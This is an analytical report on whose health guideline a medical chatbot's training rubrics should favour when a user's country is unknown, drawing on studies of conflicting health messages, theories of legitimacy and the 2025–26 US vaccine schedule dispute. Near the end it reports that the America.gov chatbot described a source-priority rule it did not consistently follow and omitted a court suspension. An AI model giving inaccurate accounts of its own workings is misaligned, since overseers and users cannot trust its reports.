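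Conflicting health advice can also affect how people respond to other advice. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2021) tested this with nearly 3,000 American adults in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses*. According to the University of Minnesota's *Prior exposure to conflicting health information reduces people's receptivity to messages* (2021), participants saw news stories and social media posts on six health topics, with or without conflicting information, twice over a month. At least a week later, those who had seen conflicting information were more resistant to advertisements for exercise, eating fruit and vegetables, and bowel cancer screening, all of which experts widely recommend.

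Harvard Chan School's *Conflicting messages lower people's desire to share and seek health information* describes a similar experiment with 3,920 people. Those who saw conflicting messages said they were less likely to look for more information. This is a problem when the most useful part of an answer is a next step the user has to take.

The results for older women are more encouraging. In *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support*, Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues (2025) asked 3,809 American women aged 65 and over whether a hypothetical older woman should stop having mammograms.

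| Messages the women saw | Average support for stopping, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 2.68 |
| One in favour of continuing, then one in favour of stopping | 3.87 |
| Only messages in favour of stopping | 4.17 |

The conflicting messages had about 80% of the effect of the consistent ones, and few women reported confusion or distrust. The group given conflicting messages always received the one about stopping last, which may have increased its effect.

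These experiments used separate messages or news stories, and they measured feelings and intentions, not whether women went for screening. They are also an imperfect guide to how readers would react to one answer that presents several guidelines. *Conflictive Uncertainty* defines conflicting information as two or more logically inconsistent statements. "Start at 40" and "start at 50" are inconsistent, but "the US panel recommends 40" and "England invites women from 50" are both true. The experiments don't establish whether readers find the second pair less confusing.

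Explaining why guidelines disagree may help. In *Sustaining positive perceptions of science in the face of conflicting health information* (2023), 1,604 American adults saw conflicting health information, some after reading a message about how scientific discovery works. Those who read such a message were less inclined to argue against the science. The message was about science in general and did not explain why guidelines differ, so the study only indirectly supports awarding points for giving the reason. The Harvard page also advises stating agreement whenever possible. An answer about mammograms could begin by saying that the panels agree screening can prevent deaths and mainly differ on when to start.

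Giving the woman only one age wouldn't necessarily protect her from conflicting advice. *Conflicting health information* cites studies in which about 50% to 75% of patients perceived conflict in cancer screening guidelines. If a chatbot tells her 40 and a friend in Manchester tells her 50, she'll still face the conflict, but without an explanation of why the ages differ.

### Where one answer is better

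In an emergency, the user needs one instruction. An answer to the parent of the child with the peanut allergy should tell them to use the auto-injector before it presents any comparison of guidelines. A rubric for such questions should give no points for mentioning disagreement between guidelines and should deduct heavily if mentioning it delays the instruction.

One answer is also better when the guidelines lead to the same action. If the woman were 55, the American and English guidelines would both recommend mammograms, and she could book one or accept her next invitation without hearing about the dispute over women in their forties. If she had found a lump, the screening ages wouldn't apply, and she should see a doctor soon wherever she lives. A rubric that rewarded mentioning disagreement in these cases would train the model to mention differences that don't affect what the user should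 do.

Some people can't use several options even when the differences matter. Rutgers' *Conflicting Health Information Compromises Attention and Emotional Responses* describes an experiment, led by Patrick Barnwell, in which 184 participants read an article with either consistent or conflicting health information and then took an attention test. Those who read the conflicting version made more errors, responded more slowly and reported a heavier mental workload. The extra effort could seriously hinder someone who is ill, frightened or not a confident reader. Someone whose only clinic offers one kind of care also gains little from a comparison with services abroad.

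For these users, a developer could reward a much shorter answer, such as "In the US, screening starts at 40. Many other countries start later, so ask your clinic what it offers." Users learn which country the age comes from and that it may not apply to them. But this approach again requires a default guideline, because someone has to decide which country's age comes first.

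## Who has the legitimacy to choose: developers, professional bodies, states or the WHO

The developer controls the reward, so in practice it decides which guideline's recommended age comes first. That power is different from legitimacy, which is the right to make a choice that others have reason to accept. Doctors' organisations, governments, the WHO and members of the public could all claim that right too.

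### Expertise, legal authority and legitimacy

A radiologist has expertise in what a mammogram can miss, and a health minister has legal authority over which mammograms the state pays for. Neither the expertise nor the authority automatically gives them the right to decide what a chatbot tells a woman when her country is unknown.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund imagines a reply to the expert who claims that right: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This objection is stronger for some medical questions than for others. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is legitimate for people who would follow their own reasons better by deferring to it than by deciding alone. A man bitten by a dog in Delhi wants to live, and a rabies specialist knows how to keep him alive, so he has good reason to defer. The 43-year-old's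 reasons include how much she would mind a false alarm, which no panel knows better than she does.

Choosing a default guideline requires legitimacy even though a chatbot only gives advice and can't make anyone book a mammogram. Users often don't know that anyone chose a guideline, so they can't object to the choice, and the same choice reaches everyone who leaves out their country. A developer could object that this standard is too demanding, since a private doctor picks a guideline without asking the public's permission. But a patient in Leeds knows that her doctor works in the British system, and she can see someone else or complain to the body that licenses doctors.

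### Four conditions for a fair decision

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s. American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments, and their members had never agreed on principles for deciding which. In *Limits to Health Care* (1997), Daniels and Sabin argued that people who disagree about the right outcome can still have reason to accept a decision if the process behind it was fair. They called such a process accountability for reasonableness and set four conditions for it.

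| Condition | What it requires | Example for a default guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | The decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone | The developer publishes which guideline it credits for breast screening, and why |
| Relevant reasons | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant | "It prevents more deaths" counts, but "most of our contractors live in Texas" doesn't |
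| Appeal | People can challenge the decision, and new evidence can change it | A doctor in Nairobi reports that a criterion conflicts with Kenyan guidance and gets a reasoned reply |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other conditions hold | An outside auditor compares the criteria with the published policy |

A silent default fails at the start, because nobody can publish or challenge reasons that never existed.

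Critics doubt that the conditions are enough. Annette Rid, in *Justice and Procedure* (2009), argued that they are too vague to ensure fair decisions. Someone also has to judge who counts as fair-minded, and that will often be the decision-maker. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005) studied how hospitals set priorities and found that some participants had much more power than others. They proposed a fifth condition, that the process should reduce such differences.

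The last criticism matters most for chatbots. A company could meet all four conditions on paper by publishing a careful defence of an American default and opening an appeals desk that replies only in English, but a woman in rural Malawi would have no realistic way to challenge the default. Daniels and Sabin reply that inviting more people doesn't guarantee fairness either, since those who turn up may not represent anyone else. It therefore makes sense to treat the conditions as necessary for legitimacy but not enough to make a default good.

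### What developers publish

Daniels and Sabin wrote their conditions for private companies, so being a private company doesn't disqualify a developer from choosing. The best argument for letting developers choose is practical, because they can see what their users ask, change thousands of criteria within days and apply one policy consistently. They also bear some responsibility for the harm their models do, even when someone else wrote the guideline.

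However, a developer may choose a default to avoid lawsuits in its largest market or to please a government that buys its products. Users elsewhere have no vote in the company and may have no practical way to sue it. Explaining the choice publicly would help outsiders detect such motives, but developers have so far published little about their reasons.

OpenAI has disclosed more than most developers by releasing HealthBench's criteria and basic figures on the physicians behind them. Dey and colleagues found American assumptions in the criteria only because they could read them. But HealthBench is a test, and companies rarely release the rubrics they use for training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* calls for models to rely on good evidence and reliable sources, but it doesn't rank health authorities for cases where they conflict.

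YouTube's 2023 policy on medical misinformation banned certain content that contradicted local health authorities or the WHO. It doesn't specify which to follow when they differ, and "local" has no meaning when the user's location is unknown. *ClinConsensus* ranks its sources, with Chinese guidelines first, which is more useful because critics can see exactly which source takes precedence. However, this ranking comes from researchers testing Chinese practice, not from a company that serves the whole world.

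Health organisations have asked developers for more openness. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, AI systems that can handle several kinds of input, the WHO asks developers to involve health workers and patients from the early stages of design, and governments to require independent audits after release, with published results broken down by type of user. In its 2023 principles, the American Medical Association calls on developers to disclose details including the clinical guidelines they used and the intended population and setting, which comes close to asking for a stated default. The World Medical Association wants a physician to remain involved when AI contributes to care, which would protect patients in a clinic but not someone typing a question at home.

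None of these documents specifies whose guideline a developer should use when the user's country is unknown. The recommendations WHO (2026) published in September cover the ethics review of AI health research, not advice to patients.

### Other candidates

Professional bodies, states, the WHO and panels of citizens each meet some of the conditions better than developers do.

| Who chooses | Public reasons | Relevant reasons | Appeal | Enforcement |
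|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Rarely, for medical defaults | Mixed with commercial ones | Feedback forms, usually with no duty to reply | Little that covers the choice of guideline |
| Professional bodies | Usually | Yes, though members may profit | Comments, mainly from experts | Little outside the profession |
| States | Usually | Yes, including cost | Elections and courts, mainly for residents | Courts |
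| WHO | Yes | Yes, mainly for health services | Outside reviewers, but no route for a patient | An internal committee |
| Citizens' panels | If the organiser publishes them | Yes, especially about values | Rarely | Depends on the organiser |

Professional bodies can judge evidence and don't have to wait for a minister's approval. Their members also treat patients, so they find out when a recommendation doesn't work. But they answer to those members, who may earn money from the care these bodies recommend, as radiologists do from mammograms. A developer that defers to the profession still has to choose which body to follow, since the American College of Physicians and the American College of Radiology disagree about mammograms.

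States have the best claim to choose a guideline for their own residents. A government that sets a screening age must provide the equipment and funding, and voters can remove it if they dislike the result. This claim doesn't cover people in other countries, even though some national laws do. If 400 of every 1,000 users with no known country live in the United States, the American government can claim to act for those 400 but not the other 600, and the developer can't tell which users are which.

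A state can still regulate a developer that operates on its territory. It could reasonably require a chatbot to give its residents the national screening age when their location is known. It has a much weaker claim to require that age for users whose location is unknown, because most of them may never have had a say in its laws. The political theorist Robert Goodin defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it (*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, 2007). For a global chatbot, this suggests that a body with members from many countries should choose the default.

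The WHO is the nearest existing body of that kind. But its mandate is to advise governments, which can adapt the advice. If a chatbot gives that advice directly to a patient, her government has no chance to adapt it first. The WHO hasn't asked for its guidelines to be every patient's default, and a developer can't give it that mandate by choosing them.

Citizens' panels suit disputes about values. In a New Zealand study by Paul and colleagues (2008), a jury of 11 women in their forties heard from experts and then considered whether the government should offer mammograms to women of their age. Almost all voted against it. They had a better claim than the radiologists to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting, since they would be the ones to experience them. But 11 women can't speak for all New Zealanders, let alone for women in other countries, and whoever chooses the experts can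 influence the verdict.

A panel can be international. The Global Assembly of 2021 chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change. A similar panel couldn't review 48,562 criteria, but it could decide a few general rules, such as how much extra harm a default may impose on users in one country to benefit those in others.

### One country, two vaccine schedules

In a dispute over childhood vaccines in the United States, a state and a professional body had competing claims to legitimacy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, publishes a schedule of recommended vaccines, normally based on advice from a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) represents most of the country's children's doctors. From 1995 the CDC and the AAP published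 a joint schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes*.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and began appointing his own. That December, the new panel voted 8 to 3 to end the recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine, leaving the decision to individual parents if the mother had tested negative for the virus. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of diseases in its routine schedule from 17 to 11 without involving ACIP.

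The CDC justified its recommendations by comparing them with those of other countries. Its acting director had consulted health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark, and the health department defended the result as "aligning U.S. guidance with international norms", as reported in CBS News' *American Academy of Pediatrics releases childhood vaccine recommendations that differ from CDC*. Later that month the AAP published its own schedule, covering 18 diseases, and argued that recommendations should reflect disease risks and health care in the United States.

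The AAP's argument is sound as a general rule. A country that tests nearly all pregnant women for hepatitis B, and reliably follows up the results, loses less protection by not vaccinating every newborn. Denmark's testing doesn't protect an American baby whose mother missed her test. A developer that averaged rich countries' guidelines to find a neutral default would make the same mistake of ignoring differences between health systems.

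Many states sided with the pediatricians. KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026) counted 28, including Washington, DC, that had rejected at least some of the federal changes by 20 January. They included every state with a Democratic governor and four with Republican governors. KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) put the number at 30 by 4 May, with 27 relying on other sources for all childhood vaccines. Alaska and Mississippi departed from the CDC only on hepatitis B at birth, according to CIDRAP's *States, health organizations reject new CDC vaccine guidance*.

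These decisions have practical effects because states determine which vaccines children need for school, as KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* (2026) explains. In February 2026, the health departments of California and Alabama relied on different schedules, so a chatbot that knew only that a parent lived in the United States couldn't identify one official schedule.

### What the court decided

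On 16 March 2026, in a lawsuit brought by the AAP and other medical groups against the government, a federal judge in Boston suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and all the new panel's votes. The judge found in the *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) that the government had probably acted unlawfully. Congress had tied insurance coverage and other benefits to ACIP's recommendations, so the CDC couldn't change the schedule without the panel. The law also requires such panels to be fairly balanced. Only six of the 15 members at the time appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026).

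The judge considered the risk to public health but decided mainly on procedural grounds. In Daniels and Sabin's terms, the medical groups had a way to appeal, and the court could enforce the rules. Chatbot users have nothing comparable if a developer changes a default without giving reasons.

The government's best argument is that voters elected a president, who chose a health secretary to change vaccine policy, and then one unelected judge stopped him. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), the Justice Department complains that this froze the national immunisation system. But winning an election doesn't entitle a government to act arbitrarily. Lisa Schultz Bressman, a law professor, argues in *Beyond Accountability* that presidential control can't by itself make an agency's decisions legitimate, because it doesn't address arbitrary decision-making.

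The dispute also shows that the body with legal authority may not be the one whose expertise doctors trust. Most pediatricians trust the AAP, but its schedule doesn't oblige insurers to pay for anything. When the AAP first published its own recommendations, in August 2025, Kennedy called them "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that they might lose legal protection if they departed from the CDC's list. Many doctors no longer trust the CDC, despite its legal power. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) quotes a Massachusetts pediatrician who had relied on the CDC for 30 years and said it had become "a completely unreputable source of information".

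Even after the ruling, experts gave different dates for the restored schedule. Georgetown CCF dates it to June 2024, while Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, dates it to July 2025, when the schedule left COVID-19 vaccination of healthy children to families and their doctors. Mosbergen's account seems to fit the ruling better, because the judge didn't suspend Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID-19 vaccines. A rubric writer who cites "the current CDC schedule" without a date could mean either version.

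President Trump has since tried to revive the changes with two orders, signed on 29 May (CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*) and 10 August. The August order again calls for 11 vaccines instead of 17. It also calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots, which are not available in the United States (WXXI News' *Trump and RFK Jr. try again to upend vaccines for kids* (2026)). Legal experts told Mosbergen that an executive order can't change the schedule by itself.

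The government's appeal covers only the blocked appointments, not the January schedule or the panel's votes (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Fourteen states and Pennsylvania's governor filed a brief supporting the medical groups (State of Arizona, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026). At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges questioned whether the lower court had properly justified blocking the appointees. In early December the panel was still frozen and Kennedy had seated no replacements.

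This table follows one recommendation through the dispute, for a newborn whose mother has tested negative for hepatitis B.

| Date | Event | Federal recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | Decades of the same advice | Vaccinate within 24 hours of birth |
| December 2025 | The CDC adopts the new panel's vote | Parents decide individually |
| January 2026 | The CDC publishes its reduced schedule | Parents decide individually |
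| 16 March 2026 | The court suspends the vote and the schedule | Vaccinate within 24 hours of birth |
| August to early December 2026 | Executive order, then appeal hearing | Vaccinate within 24 hours of birth |

A criterion written in February from the CDC's website would have been out of date by the middle of March, although the medical evidence hadn't changed. The AAP and the WHO recommended the birth dose throughout. That counts in favour of both bodies on this question, but it doesn't make professional bodies more reliable in general. If the government wins its appeal, Kennedy could rebuild the panel, and a lawful panel could vote for the same changes. The procedure would be better, but the case for vaccinating newborns would be just as strong.

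In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over, but the freeze has left it without a federal recommendation, and one is unlikely before 2027, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026). Physician groups have written their own guidance on flu shots in the meantime. A rubric that accepts only the federal recommendation would have no answer to reward for a question about the new vaccine.

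### A chatbot that preferred the newest page

At the end of September 2026 the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as answering only from official government sources. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws on about 29,000 government websites. This is a simple policy on authority, in which the state decides and the chatbot repeats what the state has published.

The physician and journalist Céline Gounder asked the America.gov chatbot 37 questions for CBS News' *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. When she asked how it handles conflicting pages, the chatbot replied that it prefers the agency that runs the programme, then the most recent official source.

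This rule led the chatbot to the wrong answer on hepatitis B. Gounder asked about the newborn vaccine in three ways, and each time the chatbot gave priority to the government's fact sheets from December 2025. They were the newest pages on the subject, but the court had suspended the recommendation in them six months earlier, which the chatbot never mentioned. A parent who followed the answer might have delayed a vaccine that the government still officially recommended.

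The article itself adds that the government has appealed, without mentioning that the appeal leaves the hepatitis B ruling alone.

The chatbot didn't always follow its own rule. When asked about insulin, it described a voluntary Medicare pilot from 2021 that capped the price at $35 a month in participating plans, but left out that Congress extended the cap to every Medicare drug plan in 2022. A model's description of its own rules is weak evidence of how it works, so the wrong hepatitis B answer may have had other causes too.

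Official sources also conflicted on a question of fact. Kennedy had ordered a change to a CDC page, which now claims that "vaccines do not cause autism" isn't an evidence-based statement. Other CDC pages still report that studies find no link. The chatbot quoted both versions and concluded that it couldn't verify a single federal position covering every vaccine. That describes the websites accurately but misleads a worried parent. A government's authority to decide which vaccines it pays for doesn't extend to the factual question of whether they cause autism.

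Many of the other answers were good. The chatbot told a person with chest pain and a numb arm to call 911, gave the poison control number first when a toddler had swallowed pills, and explained that raw milk isn't healthier than pasteurised milk. One journalist's 37 questions can't establish how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but they do show that a rule about authority needs more than a list of approved websites.

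Rubric writers can fix this by recording whether a recommendation is in force, suspended or withdrawn, alongside its jurisdiction, source and date. A grader that checked this status would have rejected the December fact sheet, even though it was official and recent. Someone also has to update the status when a court rules, because the page may not change.

### Does an unavoidable default belong to the developer?

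Developers can defend their choice of default by arguing that they have no way to avoid making one. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some users ask location-sensitive questions without naming a country.
2. A model that answers them has to put some guideline first.
3. Nobody does wrong merely by doing what they can't avoid.
4. So a developer does nothing wrong by having a default.
5. So the developer may choose which guideline it is.

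Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is too strong, because a model can ask which country the user is in, explain how the advice depends on it, or present several guidelines. But some users won't reply, and others need a short answer. Leaving these questions out of training doesn't help, since the models in Bazerbachi and colleagues' study already favoured American recommendations. A company could refuse to answer health questions, but that would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. Some default is therefore close to unavoidable for a developer that offers a general chatbot.

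Premise 3 is reasonable, and together with premise 2 it supports step 4, but step 5 doesn't follow. Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who need it. The hospital has to choose one patient, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to pick whichever she prefers. She follows allocation rules that others have set. Similarly, a developer has to have some default, but it doesn't have to be this one, and the developer can let someone else choose it.

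A better version of the argument adds that nobody with a stronger claim has made the choice. This is currently true for most questions, since neither the WHO nor any group of states has told developers what to do when the country is unknown. A surgeon with no allocation rules would still have to give the kidney to someone. Similarly, the developer may choose, but only as a stand-in for a body with a stronger claim.

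Several legal systems have rules for a similar situation. Under German law, for example, someone who finds a burst pipe in an absent neighbour's house may have it repaired without permission, but this doesn't entitle them to make unrelated changes to the house. They have to act in the neighbour's interest and according to the neighbour's presumed wishes, report what they have done as soon as they can, and normally wait for instructions if waiting would do no harm.

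A developer in this position would choose the default that best serves users whose country is unknown, even if another would suit its lawyers or its largest customer better. It would publish the choice and the reasons, answer challenges, and give up the choice when a body with a better claim to it takes over. If the Kenyan health ministry objects to a criterion in the default, the developer should follow the ministry's guideline for users known to live in Kenya, unless that guideline contradicts well-established facts. The objection is also a reason to reconsider the default for everyone else, but it does not oblige the developer to change it.

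A company that chooses the default temporarily might never give up that role. It could keep pointing out that nobody else has chosen while doing nothing to make that possible. It should therefore help set up a body to replace it, such as a panel of clinicians, guideline experts and patients from many countries, whose members the company can't dismiss for disagreeing with it. The clinicians could settle what the evidence shows, and patients would have an equal say in how to weigh benefits against harms.

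A panel's workload depends on how many conversations contain a real clinical conflict. At the low end of the earlier range, about 190 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, a panel that settled five a week would finish in about nine months. At the high end, around 3,050, it would need nearly 12 years, so it would have to decide by topic, with one ruling for breast screening and another for rabies.
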